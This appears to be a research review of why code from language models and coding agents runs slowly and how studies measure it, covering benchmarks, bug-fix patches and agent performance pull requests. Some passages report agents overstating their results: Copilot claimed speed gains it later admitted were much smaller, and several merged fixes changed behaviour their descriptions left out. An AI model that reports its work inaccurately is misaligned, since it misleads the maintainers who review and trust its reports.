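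Relative standard deviation measures how much the run times of several programs differ. It is the standard deviation of the programs' average times divided by the overall average. If three bug fixes average 98, 100 and 102 milliseconds, the standard deviation is 2 milliseconds and the relative standard deviation is 2%. But this figure does not reflect how much each fix's time varies from run to run.

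Welch ANOVA takes that variation into account. It compares the differences between the programs' averages with the variation among each program's own runs, and it doesn't require all the programs to be equally noisy. With five runs of each fix in the example, it would give these results:

| Standard deviation of each fix's runs | Relative standard deviation between fixes | p-value from Welch ANOVA |
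|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ms | 2% | 0.000007 |
| 5 ms | 2% | 0.51 |

Peng and colleagues recommend Welch ANOVA because relative standard deviation can miss real differences. Their example is a bug in xarray, a Python library for labelled arrays. The relative standard deviation between five fixes was only 0.075%, but Welch ANOVA gave a p-value of 0.002. The fixes used two strategies, and every fix using one differed significantly from every fix using the other.

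The difference was real but tiny. A relative standard deviation of 0.075% implies a gap of about 0.14% between the two groups, which no user would notice. A significance test shows only that a difference probably exists, so a study also needs to report how much slower the code is.

### Static rules and profilers

A static performance rule looks for code that is often slow, without running it. For example, one rule flags Java code that copies an array one element at a time. Li and colleagues collected 159 rules from research papers and industry documentation, and applied three tools to code from Copilot, Copilot Chat, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. They then checked 50 of the warnings by hand:

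| Tool | Language | Warnings checked | Real performance problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qodana | Python | 38 | 16 (42%) |
| SpotBugs | Java | 4 | 2 (50%) |
| PMD | Java | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| All | | 50 | 23 (46%) |

Some of the false alarms had nothing to do with speed, such as a warning about a variable with the same name as Python's built-in `str`.

Static rules also miss slow code. On MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems, the tools gave warnings for 8% of Copilot Chat's correct solutions and 32% of Copilot's. When the researchers ran the code, 47% of Copilot Chat's solutions were slower than the reference solution, compared with 17% of Copilot's. A general rule is unlikely to flag the prime-factor loop, because nothing about its form is wrong and recognizing the wasted work requires knowing that the search can stop at the square root.

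A profiler runs the program and records where it spends its time. In one of Copilot's solutions, Python's cProfile gave the following results for a function that selects the strings containing a given piece of text:

| Function | Calls | Time, including functions it calls | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| `check` (the test) | 1 | 67.9 µs | 100% |
| `filter_by_substring` | 120 | 50.8 µs | 75% |
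| `append` | 270 | 15.0 µs | 22% |
| `disable` (stops the profiler) | 1 | 5.8 µs | 9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a function's time includes time spent in the functions it calls. The profile shows that `filter_by_substring` is the function to try to speed up, but not whether a faster version is possible. In such a short test, stopping the profiler accounts for 9% of the measured time.

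### Efficiency scores

To rank models, a benchmark has to combine the results from many tasks. Averaging the speed-ups can be misleading. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model whose code runs at half the speed of another's on 99 tasks and 100 times as fast on one. Its average speed-up is

(99 × 0.5 + 1 × 100) / 100 = 1.495,

so it appears to be about 50% faster, although its code is slower on almost every task.

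EvalPerf instead compares each solution with a ranked set of correct solutions from 21 open models. Suppose these fall into four groups, ordered from slowest to fastest, containing 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the solutions. A new solution that is faster than the slowest member of the third group, but not the slowest member of the fourth, scores 40 + 30 + 20 = 90. One that is faster than the slowest member of the fourth group scores 100, even if there is a much faster algorithm that none of the models produced.

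The score covers only correct solutions, since a fast wrong answer is useless. As a result, failing a hard task doesn't lower a model's score, but solving it slowly does. StarCoder 7B had a higher efficiency score than the instruction-tuned CodeLlama 70B (83.2 against 79.2), although it solved only 24% of the problems in HumanEval+, while CodeLlama solved 62.5%. To make the comparison fairer, Liu and colleagues also scored pairs of models on only the tasks that both had solved.

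### Comparing a new model with the old one

A team switching to a new model may want to know whether it writes slower code than the old one. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva et al., 2025) introduced a tool for this comparison, and uses "regression" to mean that the new model's code is worse than the old model's. Both models write ten solutions for each task. If both produce correct code, the tool runs each correct solution five times and applies the Mann-Whitney test to the times. The table shows the share of tasks on which the newer or smaller model's code was significantly faster or slower. BigCodeBench's tasks are more realistic than HumanEval+'s and use libraries heavily.

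| Change of model | Benchmark | Faster | Slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o | HumanEval+ | 65.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o | BigCodeBench | 10.4% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4o mini | HumanEval+ | 0.6% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4o mini | BigCodeBench | 21.1% | 15.4% |

The paper's summary describes the third row as a performance degradation of up to 80%, but that figure is the share of tasks that became slower. The table doesn't show how much slower they became.

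The result may also be a poor guide to real use. ReCatcher can use large inputs, but Abbassi and colleagues had none, so they timed the code on ordinary functional tests. With up to 50 timings per model on each task, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. When timings shift in the same direction on almost every task, a difference in test conditions could also be the cause. These models are now old, but a team could use the same method on current ones with more demanding inputs.

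### Speed tests that a project can run on every change

The simplest speed test sets a time limit. Qi and colleagues describe one that the coding agent Devin added to the scheduling software Cal.com. Devin had sped up a function that finds free appointments, reportedly from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds, and its test failed if processing 2,000 date ranges took 2 seconds or more. A maintainer suggested lowering the limit to 1 second. Either limit would catch a return to the old speed, but even with the 1-second limit, the function could take 14 times as long as it does now and still pass.

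A lower limit would catch smaller slowdowns, but it would also cause false alarms on a busy test machine. An alternative is to time the code with two input sizes. In the pandas example from the first section, doubling the number of rows quadruples the copying in the `append` loop but doubles it with a single `concat`. For large tables, the ratio between the two times should reveal the loop whether the computer is fast or slow.

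A project can also time its existing functional tests. Peng and colleagues timed the test that failed before each bug fix and passed afterwards. This saves writing a new test, but only 339 of 1,000 problems had a suitable one. The others had several such tests, had one that couldn't be run repeatedly, or used files or a network. The time a test spends preparing data also makes the difference between two fixes look smaller, and its inputs may be too easy for any difference to show.

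Detecting smaller slowdowns requires a controlled comparison of the old and new versions. Tools such as asv can run a project's benchmarks. asv's *Tuning timing measurements* advises users to close other applications, fix the processor's speed and reserve a core. The benchmarking instructions from LLVM, a compiler project, also include switching off the second thread on each core and running the program ten times. Projects that test their code on rented cloud machines often can't control these settings. Qi and colleagues cite research by Laaber and colleagues in which a 10% slowdown was detectable in the cloud only when both versions ran on the same machine in random order.

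Speed tests also take a lot of time to write and run. In other studies that Qi and colleagues cite, the speed tests of ten Java and Go projects took between 11 minutes and 8.75 hours, often too long to run on every change. In 48% of 111 Java projects with speed tests, a single developer had written all of them, and only 16% of the projects used a proper benchmarking tool. Among coding agents' pull requests meant to fix a performance problem, just 11% included a speed test or benchmark.

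## What makes generated code slow?

Generated code is slow mainly because models choose unsuitable functions, repeat work in loops or use poor algorithms. These causes are easiest to see in short, self-contained programs, because researchers can compare them line by line with another solution. Most of the evidence comes from models released in 2025 or earlier, which are now several generations old. Studies differ on whether generated code is slower than human code, largely because some compare it with an expert's code and others with an average programmer's.

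### Four tools on short problems

Li and colleagues, whose prime-factor example appears in the previous section, tested GitHub Copilot, Copilot Chat (running GPT-4.1), CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. They used three sets of Python problems (HumanEval, MBPP and EvalPerf) and one Java set (AixBench), for which they ran only static checks. They discarded every program that failed its tests and compared the rest with a reference solution.

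The table shows how many of the correct Python programs were significantly slower:

| Tool | HumanEval | MBPP | EvalPerf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 38 of 134 (28%) | 142 of 856 (17%) | 74 of 103 (72%) |
| CodeLlama 7B | 14 of 110 (13%) | 113 of 723 (16%) | 72 of 97 (74%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 27 of 84 (32%) | 115 of 815 (14%) | 70 of 91 (77%) |
| Copilot Chat | 50 of 151 (33%) | 393 of 828 (47%) | 82 of 109 (75%) |

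EvalPerf's demanding inputs make slow code easier to detect, but its comparison is also tougher. HumanEval and MBPP use one human-written solution as the reference, whereas Li and colleagues chose the fastest of several programs written by other language models for EvalPerf. The rates of 72% to 77% therefore show that a tool's first answer is usually slower than the fastest of several model-written programs, and are little evidence of how the tools compare with human programmers.

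These counts don't show how much slower the programs were, and some of the differences may be very small.

Li and colleagues also measured memory and processor use. Of Copilot's 134 correct HumanEval programs, 77 were worse than the reference on at least one of the three measures. Of those 77, 38 were slower, and nearly all of the other 39 counted as worse because they used more of the processor. A program that uses more of the processor but takes no longer to run isn't clearly worse, so the 38 slower programs are a better guide than all 77.

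### Four causes

To find the causes, two researchers independently read the flagged programs beside the reference solutions, and a third helped settle disagreements. They found four main causes with eleven sub-types. The table adds up their counts for all four tools and all four sets of problems:

| Cause | Sub-types |
|---|---|
| Inefficient function calls (419) | unsuitable API (383), excessive recursion (33), unnecessary helper function (3) |
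| Inefficient algorithms (277) | missed mathematical shortcut (184), wasteful conditions (93) |
| Inefficient loops (241) | nested loops (135), creating objects in a loop (68), joining strings in a loop (38) |
| Poor use of language features (153) | neglected built-in features (118), inefficient exception handling (26), unused variables (9) |

The most common sub-type is an API that works but does more than the task needs. In one Java problem, the generated code made a random fraction and converted it to a whole number, although Java can produce the whole number directly:

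```java
int slower = (int) (Math.random() * 6);
int faster = random.nextInt(6);
```

The other two sub-types in this group also involve extra calls. One function checked whether a number was a power of another by calling itself repeatedly, which can exhaust the space Python allows for nested calls. In another program, Copilot Chat wrote a separate function just to change a comma to a decimal point and convert the result to a number.

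Algorithms can make a much larger difference. One HumanEval problem asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A generated solution repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger, as in the first function below. The second uses remainders instead:

```python
def gcd_slower(a, b):
    while a != b:
        if a > b:
            a -= b
        else:
            b -= a
    return a

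def gcd_faster(a, b):
    while b:
        a, b = b, a % b
    return a
```

For the inputs 1,000,000 and 1, the first loop runs 999,999 times and the second runs once. For 6 and 4, both run twice, so a test with small numbers would not reveal the difference. Li and colleagues classify this example under wasteful conditions. Adding up an arithmetic sequence term by term when a formula gives the total is an example of a missed mathematical shortcut.

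The loop problems often involve repeated copying. A Python string can't change once it exists, so adding to it in a loop can mean copying all the text so far:

```python
def numbers_slower(n):
    text = "0"
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        text += " " + str(i)
    return text

def numbers_faster(n):
    return " ".join(str(i) for i in range(n + 1))
```

The standard Python interpreter can often extend a string without copying it, so repeatedly appending to a string is often faster than it looks. Nested loops are a more reliable sign of slow code. In one MBPP problem, the generated code sorted the rows of a matrix by comparing and swapping them in a nested loop, so doubling the number of rows roughly quadrupled the work.

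The last group covers code that ignores what the language already provides. One program calculated the magnitude of a complex number by hand, although Python has a built-in function for it:

```python
def magnitude_by_hand(x, y):
    return (x**2 + y**2) ** 0.5

def magnitude_built_in(x, y):
    return abs(complex(x, y))
```

The built-in version is easier to read, but any speedup is a tiny fraction of a second per call. Li and colleagues say only that it "could" be faster. Inefficient exception handling appeared almost entirely in Java, where some programs caught specific errors and wrapped them in general ones.

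Unsuitable APIs and missed mathematical shortcuts together make up 52% of the recorded causes. The paper's text puts their share at over 70%, which doesn't match its tables. These counts show how often each pattern appeared, not how much it slowed the code. The researchers did not fix each cause separately and measure the speedup, so an unused variable counts as much as a loop with a million unnecessary iterations.

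Many slower programs also have no recorded cause. For Copilot Chat on MBPP, 393 programs were slower than the reference, but the researchers recorded only 203 causes, which leaves at least 190 programs unexplained. Some of these may have differed too little from the reference for a reader to notice anything wrong.

### Asking for faster code

Li and colleagues then tried two prompts with the same four tools. The few-shot prompt contained examples based on the eleven sub-types, each pairing slow generated code with a faster human version. The chain-of-thought prompt was an instruction, without examples, to consider the requirements, the most efficient algorithm and possible optimizations before writing the program.

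The table combines the results for the four tools. It includes only problems that a tool solved correctly with all three prompts:

| Benchmark | Programs compared | Slower, original prompt | Slower, few-shot | Slower, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 390 | 109 (28%) | 46 (12%) | 95 (24%) |
| MBPP | 2,753 | 687 (25%) | 439 (16%) | 774 (28%) |
| EvalPerf | 352 | 260 (74%) | 252 (72%) | 267 (76%) |

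The examples clearly helped on HumanEval and MBPP but made almost no difference on EvalPerf. The tools may have learned from them to avoid small overheads rather than to find the fastest algorithm, which matters more when inputs are demanding. Some of the examples also seem to have come from the same problem sets, but too few to explain the whole improvement.

The chain-of-thought results varied widely. On MBPP, the prompt raised the number of slower Copilot programs from 127 to 229 but cut DeepSeek-Coder's from 89 to 48. The prompt was a weak test of reasoning because it also required the models to output only code, so they could not write out their thinking.

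Changing the prompt also affected correctness. DeepSeek-Coder solved 84 HumanEval problems with the original prompt, but only 42 with all three.

### How often is the algorithm to blame?

In the results from Li and colleagues, unsuitable function calls were more common than poor algorithms, but most of their problems were simple. Qing, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *EFFIBENCH-X*, used 623 harder problems, mostly from programming competitions, where choosing the right algorithm is often the main challenge. They tested 26 models in Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, Ruby and Go. For three of the models, all now old, they also sorted the causes of slow code:

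| Cause | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 37.1% | 29.9% | 28.0% |
| Inefficient implementation | 16.3% | 28.2% | 29.0% |
| Repeated computation | 22.9% | 22.9% | 29.5% |
| Reading and writing data | 17.5% | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| Data structure | 6.2% | 7.6% | 8.2% |

Qing and colleagues found that poor algorithms were the most common problem for GPT-4o and, by a small margin, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, repeated computation and inefficient implementation were both slightly more common. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the algorithm is the dominant problem across models. Like the counts from Li and colleagues, these shares measure how often each problem occurs, not how much time it wastes. Poor algorithms could still account for most of the lost time, because the delay they cause grows fastest with input size.

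For *Unveiling Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Code* (2025), researchers read 492 HumanEval+ solutions by CodeLlama 7B, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and CodeGemma 7B and sorted the faults into 19 types. They found performance problems in 34% of the programs. The most common were wasted memory (18.7%) and algorithms whose running time grew faster than necessary (18.5%).

These figures aren't comparable with the counts from Li and colleagues, because the researchers judged the code by reading it and included incorrect programs (68.5% of all the programs had faults in their logic).

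The researchers also surveyed 58 people, almost all of whom used language models for coding. Before seeing the list of faults, 13 of them complained about outdated methods or mismatched library versions, and 6 mentioned poor performance. Respondents generally put correctness first and sped up code by hand only when they needed to.

Some evidence suggests that newer models still have difficulty choosing an algorithm. *FrontierOR* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and others on large optimization problems. It attributes their programs' inefficiency to the problem setup, search method and stopping point, as well as to slow implementation.

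### Experts and average programmers

Studies based on the same website, LeetCode, have reached opposite conclusions about whether models write slower code than people. LeetCode publishes programming problems and tests the solutions that users submit.

The benchmark EffiBench compares generated code with a fast human solution to each LeetCode problem. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), code from the 42 models tested was generally slower than the human solutions. *ShortCoder* (2026) reports that GPT-4's programs took 3.12 times as long as the human solutions on average and 13.89 times as long in the worst case. Programs from the best open model, StarCoder2 15B, took 2.59 times as long, according to *Green Code or Costly Code?* (2026).

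Other studies have used LeetCode's own rankings, which show the percentage of accepted submissions that a program beats. Siroš, Singelée and Preneel (2024), in *GitHub Copilot*, tested Copilot on 1,760 problems. Its accepted solutions beat an average of 60% of submissions in Python, 63% in C++ and 73% in Java and Rust. Coignion, Quinton and Rouvoy (2024), in *A Performance Study of LLM-Generated Code on Leetcode*, tested 18 models, but the average of 73% they reported comes from only one, CodeGen 6B.

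Both results can be right. Suppose the fastest human program takes 1 second and 75% of human programs take more than 2 seconds. A model's program that takes 2 seconds is faster than 75% of the human programs but takes twice as long as the fastest one.

The LeetCode rankings also overstate the speed of the models' code, because they leave out failures. LeetCode rejects any program that exceeds its time limit, so the slowest code is never ranked. In the study by Coignion and colleagues, only 3.6% of 210,120 solutions passed every check. The researchers excluded another 4,863 because they took more than 10 seconds on large inputs.

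The rankings are unreliable. Coignion and colleagues submitted the same Copilot solutions twice, before and after testing the other models, and the solutions' average ranking fell from 77% to 54%. A difference of a few milliseconds can also change a ranking by tens of percentage points. On one C++ problem in the study by Siroš and colleagues, a program with a recorded time of 0 milliseconds ranked at 100%, one that took 4 milliseconds at 66%, and one that took 9 milliseconds at 17%.

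Copilot may also have memorized some answers. For five problems, its output contained links to LeetCode, though the prompt had none. Coignion and colleagues reduced this risk by using only problems published in 2023, after the training data was collected for every model except possibly Copilot.

*EvoCodeBench* (2026) reports that accepted solutions from leading models are typically faster than more than half of human submissions. The models it tested include Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

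EffiBench-X deliberately sets a higher standard. For each problem, Qing and colleagues collected accepted expert solutions and used the fastest one as the reference. If T is a program's running time, its score is

min(1, T of expert / T of model),

or 0 if the program fails a test. The best model, Qwen3 32B, averaged 62.2%, which the paper describes as about 62% of human efficiency. But Qwen3 solved only 70.4% of the problems, so failures account for 29.6 of the 37.8 missing points. On the problems it solved, its average score was 62.2 / 70.4 ≈ 88%.

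The same calculation for four other models gives the fourth column below:

| Model | Overall score | Problems solved | Score on solved problems | Median speed relative to expert | Faster than expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 17.0% | 36.1% | 47% | 77% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o | 24.5% | 43.6% | 56% | 82% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.8% | 79.4% | 60% | 91% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.8% | 56.2% | 85% | 97% | 20.7% |

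Gemini 2.5 Pro's median score on solved problems was much higher than its average. This suggests its typical program was nearly as fast as the expert's, while a minority of very slow ones pulled the average down. GPT-4o's average score on solved problems also differed by programming language, at about 78% in Python but only 33% in C++.

Newer models also write less efficient data science code than strong human solutions. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The human solutions scored 86.6% for efficiency, while the best model, Kimi K2.5, scored 73.6%. Hardware can affect such comparisons. *PerfArena* (2026) describes earlier research in which generated programs matched or beat efficient human code in some settings and did much worse in others.

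An early experiment compared people with and without an AI assistant. Erhabor, Udayashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Runtime Performance of C++ Code*, asked 32 programmers to solve two problems, one with that year's version of Copilot and one without. The first problem was to read records from three large files, and the second was to update lists of numbers using several threads at once. The table gives the running times of the correct programs:

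| Problem | Mean, with Copilot | Mean, without | Median, with Copilot | Median, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files | 34.9 s | 26.0 s | 34.9 s | 34.5 s |
| Using threads | 1.90 s | 1.63 s | 0.945 s | 0.944 s |

The medians are almost the same, so Copilot did not slow the typical participant. The means differ for the file problem because a few people working without Copilot found a much better method, and the fastest of their programs took about 4 seconds. With Copilot, 15 of the 16 participants opened and closed a file for every record, mostly because they accepted Copilot's suggestion. The researchers' own best solution, which opened each file once and read its records in order, took 5.2 seconds.

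The paper calls the differences statistically significant, but its test treated 32 runs of each program as separate results. For the file problem, that turned 28 programs into 896 observations, which makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. All 16 programs written with Copilot for this problem were correct, compared with 12 of the 16 written without it.

### Does training for correctness make code slow?

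Researchers have documented the wasteful patterns in generated code much better than the reasons models produce them. Coignion and colleagues suggest that models learn to write valid code rather than fast code. *ShortCoder* adds that most public code puts correctness ahead of speed, and that a model writing one token at a time may not plan the program as a whole.

These explanations are plausible conjectures. Neither Coignion and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested the effect of training. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, rewarding one only for correct code and the other for code that is both correct and fast.

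The indirect evidence shows only that correctness and speed don't always improve together. Coignion and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.08) between how often a model solved a problem and how long its solutions took to run. In *DSEffi-Bench*, Kimi K2.5 had the best efficiency score but solved only 40.2% of the tasks, the lowest share among the leading models. But its efficiency score covers only the tasks it solved, which may have been easier to solve efficiently.

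Training for correctness can also reward speed to some extent. Tests for competition problems usually have a time limit, so a program that is too slow counts as wrong. Training on such tests discourages very slow algorithms, but it doesn't reward speeding up a program that already finishes in time.

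## Do coding agents slow down real projects?

Coding agents sometimes slow down the projects they work on, but the risk depends on the kind of change. When agents fix ordinary bugs, their patches run about as fast on average as the developers' own, and only a few are much slower. Their pull requests meant to speed up code are less dependable. When researchers re-ran 82 of them, 32 made the code faster and 22 made it slower.

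### Patches that fix bugs

Peng, Hu and colleagues, whose timing method is described earlier, also compared four models' bug fixes with the developers' own. The bugs came from SWE-bench and SWE-bench-Live, two benchmarks built from real problems in open-source Python projects. All four models ran in the same agent software, and the tests checked only whether the project behaved correctly.

Of the 339 bugs with a suitable test, 262 had at least two different correct fixes, counting the developer's, and the fixes for 42% of those differed detectably in instruction count. For each bug, the researchers divided the cost of the model's fix by the cost of the developer's, and then combined the ratios with a geometric mean:

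G = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

With a geometric mean, a fix that takes half as long as the developer's and one that takes twice as long cancel out, because (0.5 × 2)^(1/2) = 1. An ordinary average would give 1.25 and suggest a slowdown.

The last three columns of the table show the computing resources needed to run each model's fixes, as a percentage of those needed to run the developer's fixes, for bugs that all four models fixed. Figures below 100% mean the model's fixes used fewer resources.

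| Model | Bugs fixed, of 339 | Instructions, all 211 shared bugs | Instructions, 90 bugs with a detectable difference | Running time, all 211 shared bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 82.0% | 98.9% | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.4% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.3% | 99.3% | 98.4% | 99.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 83.2% | 100.7% | 101.7% | 100.7% |

The paper's headline range of 97.5% to 101.7% covers only the 90 bugs where the fixes differed detectably in instruction count. Across all 211 bugs, every model's fixes came within about 1% of the developers' fixes.

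Most of the individual differences were tiny too, which averages this close to 100% don't guarantee, because large gains and losses can cancel out. The relative standard deviation in instruction count between the fixes was 0.21% for the typical bug and 133% in the most extreme case.

The models also often wrote exactly the same fix as the developer. On SWE-bench, this was true of 48% of Claude's correct fixes, compared with 26% on SWE-bench-Live, which has more recent bugs. The researchers suggest that the older bugs have simpler solutions, but Claude may also have seen some of the fixes in training. Qwen's share was higher on the newer benchmark (56%) than on the older one (40%).

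These figures do not show whether the projects became slower than before, because the timed tests fail on the old code. The researchers used the developer's fix as the reference solution instead. They also left out tests that use files or a network, so they would probably miss the slowdown from a fix that sends a separate database query for every row of a table.

Peng, Hu and colleagues conclude that a model's success at fixing bugs is independent of how fast its fixes run, and they describe the models' rankings on the two measures as nearly reversed. Their four models are too few to establish either claim. Of the 24 possible ways to order four models, 10 would show a correlation at least as strong as this one, positive or negative.

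### A slow dependency comes back

One of the larger differences in the study comes from astropy, a Python library for astronomy. Its `minversion` function, which checks whether an installed package is recent enough, used to compare version numbers with a parser from `pkg_resources`, a large module. A developer replaced that parser with a lighter one, `LooseVersion`, which cut astropy's import time from 0.28 to 0.16 seconds.

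In the same change, the developer removed a step that shortened version numbers such as `0.12dev` to `0.12` before the comparison. The step turned out to be necessary, because `LooseVersion` stops with an error when it has to compare the text `dev` with a number. The models had to fix this error, and together with the developer they found three ways to do it:

| Fix | Author | Instructions | Time |
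|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the missing step | developer, DeepSeek | 48.8 billion | 3.97 s |
| Keep `LooseVersion`, but use `pkg_resources` if it fails | Claude | 64.9 billion | 5.49 s |
| Always use `pkg_resources` | GPT-5.6, Qwen | 103.4 billion | 9.15 s |

All three fixes pass the functional test. The times cover many repetitions, so a single version check is fast with any of the fixes. But the times exclude loading `pkg_resources`, which happens during the warm-up runs. The fixes by GPT-5.6 and Qwen could therefore undo part of the earlier improvement in import time, and neither the functional test nor the speed test would show it. A reviewer who remembered why `pkg_resources` had been removed would probably object.

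### Older studies of patch quality

An earlier study, *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2025), seemed to find a much larger gap between models and developers. It compared fixes for 17 bugs that Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-Reasoner and GPT-4o had all fixed. The tests took 23.4 seconds on average with GPT-4o's fixes and 14.3 seconds with the developers'.

This gap is more likely to come from the measurements than from the fixes. The researchers later asked GPT-4o to rewrite its fixes, with a different goal each time. For one bug in the web framework Django, the test time fell from 38.8 seconds to 14.1 when the goal was speed, but it also fell to 14.0 when the goal was easier maintenance. Memory use rose from 43 to 223 MB when the goal was speed and fell to about 21 MB for each of the other goals. Different test conditions would explain these changes better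 than the few lines of code in each fix.

In *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, the same group (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models write more efficient fixes than older ones. On 71 bugs that both Claude Opus 4.6 and the older Claude Sonnet 4 had fixed, Opus's fixes used slightly more processor time (a median difference of 0.05 seconds, or 0.7%) and 2% more memory. On 56 bugs that both DeepSeek V3.2 and the older R1 had fixed, the difference in processor time was not significant and the difference in memory was 0.2%. The memory differences were about as large as the variation between runs.

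Most of these fixes were short, which makes a slowdown unlikely. On the shared bugs, Opus changed a median of three lines and Sonnet six. CodeQL and CodeScene, two tools that scan code for quality problems, also found no clear difference between the generations.

The study also shows that comparing models on different bugs can easily create a false improvement. Across all the bugs that each model fixed, the tests used a median of 5.93 seconds of processor time with Opus's fixes and 5.97 with Sonnet's, which is almost the same. The averages were 10.2 and 17.9 seconds, making Opus's 43% lower, but this was because the models had fixed different bugs and a few slow tests raised Sonnet's average.

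### Which speed-ups do maintainers accept?

Qi and colleagues searched AIDev, a public dataset of coding agents' pull requests on GitHub, for those meant to make software faster. Using a text filter, language models and their own reading, they identified 1,262 performance fixes by six agents: Copilot, Codex, Devin, Cursor, Claude Code and Jules. The fixes were spread over 582 projects with more than 100 stars each. By October 2025, when the data ends, projects had merged 625 of the fixes and rejected 480, an acceptance rate of 57% among those decided. The other 157 were still open.

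Agents most often worked on repeated calculations (27% of fixes) and redundant data processing (17%), and their most common remedy was to store a result and reuse it. In 46% of cases, the remedy required changing several files together.

Of the fixes they decided on, projects merged from 30% for Devin to 73% for Codex, Claude Code and Jules. Much of this difference comes from who controls the merge. With Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, the pull request usually comes from the account of the person running the agent, who can often merge it without anyone else's approval. These people merged 306 of their own agents' fixes, 209 of them within an hour, and 97% of those 209 had no written comment.

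One of the fast merges was a 19-line Codex fix to the audio library wavesurfer.js, which the owner accepted after four minutes. The new code was meant to store a spectrogram's frequency data so that zooming would not recalculate it. But it never set the field it used to check whether the stored data was still valid, so it recalculated the data every time.

A project's history with agents predicted acceptance better than the content of the fix did. Projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of the performance fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Qi and colleagues found no sign that including tests or measurements in a pull request made it more likely to be merged. Merged fixes tended to have a larger share of deletions, at 26% of changed lines compared with 15% in rejected fixes.

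Maintainers rarely discussed whether a change worked. They gave no reason for 61% of rejections and asked for a measurement in only 3%. In one such case, a reviewer asked what a new cache for a Skyrim graphics mod would save in practice. Copilot replied that the gains were much smaller than it had first described, and the pull request closed four hours after it opened.

### Do merged speed-ups work?

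To find out whether accepted changes worked, Qi and colleagues rebuilt 30 merged fixes and compared the code before and after each one. They ran both versions 12 times at each of three input sizes, and used the largest size for the verdict. A fix "delivered" if it reduced the median cost by at least 5%, the difference was statistically significant, and the measured range included or exceeded any improvement that the pull request had claimed. The results were:

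- **18 fixes** delivered.
- **3 fixes** made the code faster, but by less than claimed.
- **6 fixes** made no significant difference of at least 5%.
- **3 fixes** made the code slower.

In the median case, the old version took 1.8 times as long to run as the new one. But the benefit often depended on the amount of data, and eight fixes were slower than the old code at one of the three sizes. In the Java library java-util, for example, an agent replaced a search through every key with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range it has to check. The new code was 4.8 times as fast with 600 keys, but 9% slower with the four keys in the pull request's test.

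The new search also missed a key when a program added keys in descending order, because binary search works only if the keys are in order. The project later fixed this bug.

Such errors were common. The researchers generated extra tests for every changed line and ran them on both versions, and the output differed for 24 of the 30 fixes. In ten cases the difference was intended or harmless. The other 14 fixes changed the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions did not mention, and ten of these failed or gave different results on inputs the function would normally receive. One of them altered a rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests, so that it let a blocked client back in once more than 1,024 clients were active.

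The tests in the pull requests gave little protection against failed fixes. In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests could run on the old code, they passed there too, so passing them did not show that the fix worked.

Qi and colleagues also re-ran 23 rejected fixes whose pull requests reported a measurement. Six achieved at least half of the claimed improvement, four achieved less than half, and 13 did not reproduce it, including six that were slower than the old code. A cache for an add-on to the 3D program Blender made one benchmark 57 times slower. The agent missed this because it took both its "before" and "after" measurements on the same branch of the project.

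Of the merged fixes, 10% slowed the code, compared with 26% of the rejected ones. The researchers tested the two groups differently, so this gap doesn't show that maintainers recognise bad fixes. They chose merged fixes that were easy to rebuild and run. For most of the rejected ones, an agent had to write its own test program, which it ran only three times per version. Even if the 30 merged fixes were a random sample, the true share that slowed the code could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. The agents tested are also now more than a year old.

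### Checking the stated reason

Most performance pull requests include an explanation of why the new code should be faster. *Below the Stopwatch* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues, 2026) tests these explanations by recording what the processor and the kernel did while the code ran. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and programs must go through it to read a file, use the network or start a thread. If the explanation is that a program now reads a file once instead of many times, the kernel should receive fewer requests to read it.

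The check works as follows:

1. A language model reads the pull request and identifies the reason it gives, such as storing a result or removing a lock.
2. A list that the researchers drew up in advance gives the signals that should change. Less locking, for example, should reduce the time that threads spend waiting for locks.
3. Claude Code builds the project before and after the change, and writes a program that runs the changed lines. It sees the code but not the pull request's description, so it can't design the program to suit the claim.
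4. The system runs the old version, the new version and the old version again. The second set of old runs shows how much the results vary when nothing has changed.
5. A signal counts as present if it moves at least 10% in the expected direction and every new run lies beyond every old run.

When the researchers applied the last rule to the two sets of old runs, it found no change in any of 1,796 tests.

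The study took a random sample of 150 from 1,343 pull requests for Python code and tried to build them. Claude Code produced a usable test program for 91, at a cost of about $0.37 per pull request, and 82 remained after further checks. A change counted as faster if it reduced the median running time by at least 5% and every run of the new code was faster than every run of the old code.

| | Faster | No clear change | Slower |
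|---|---|---|---|
| Expected signal appeared | 28 | 3 | 3 |
| Expected signal did not appear | 4 | 25 | 19 |
| All | 32 | 28 | 22 |

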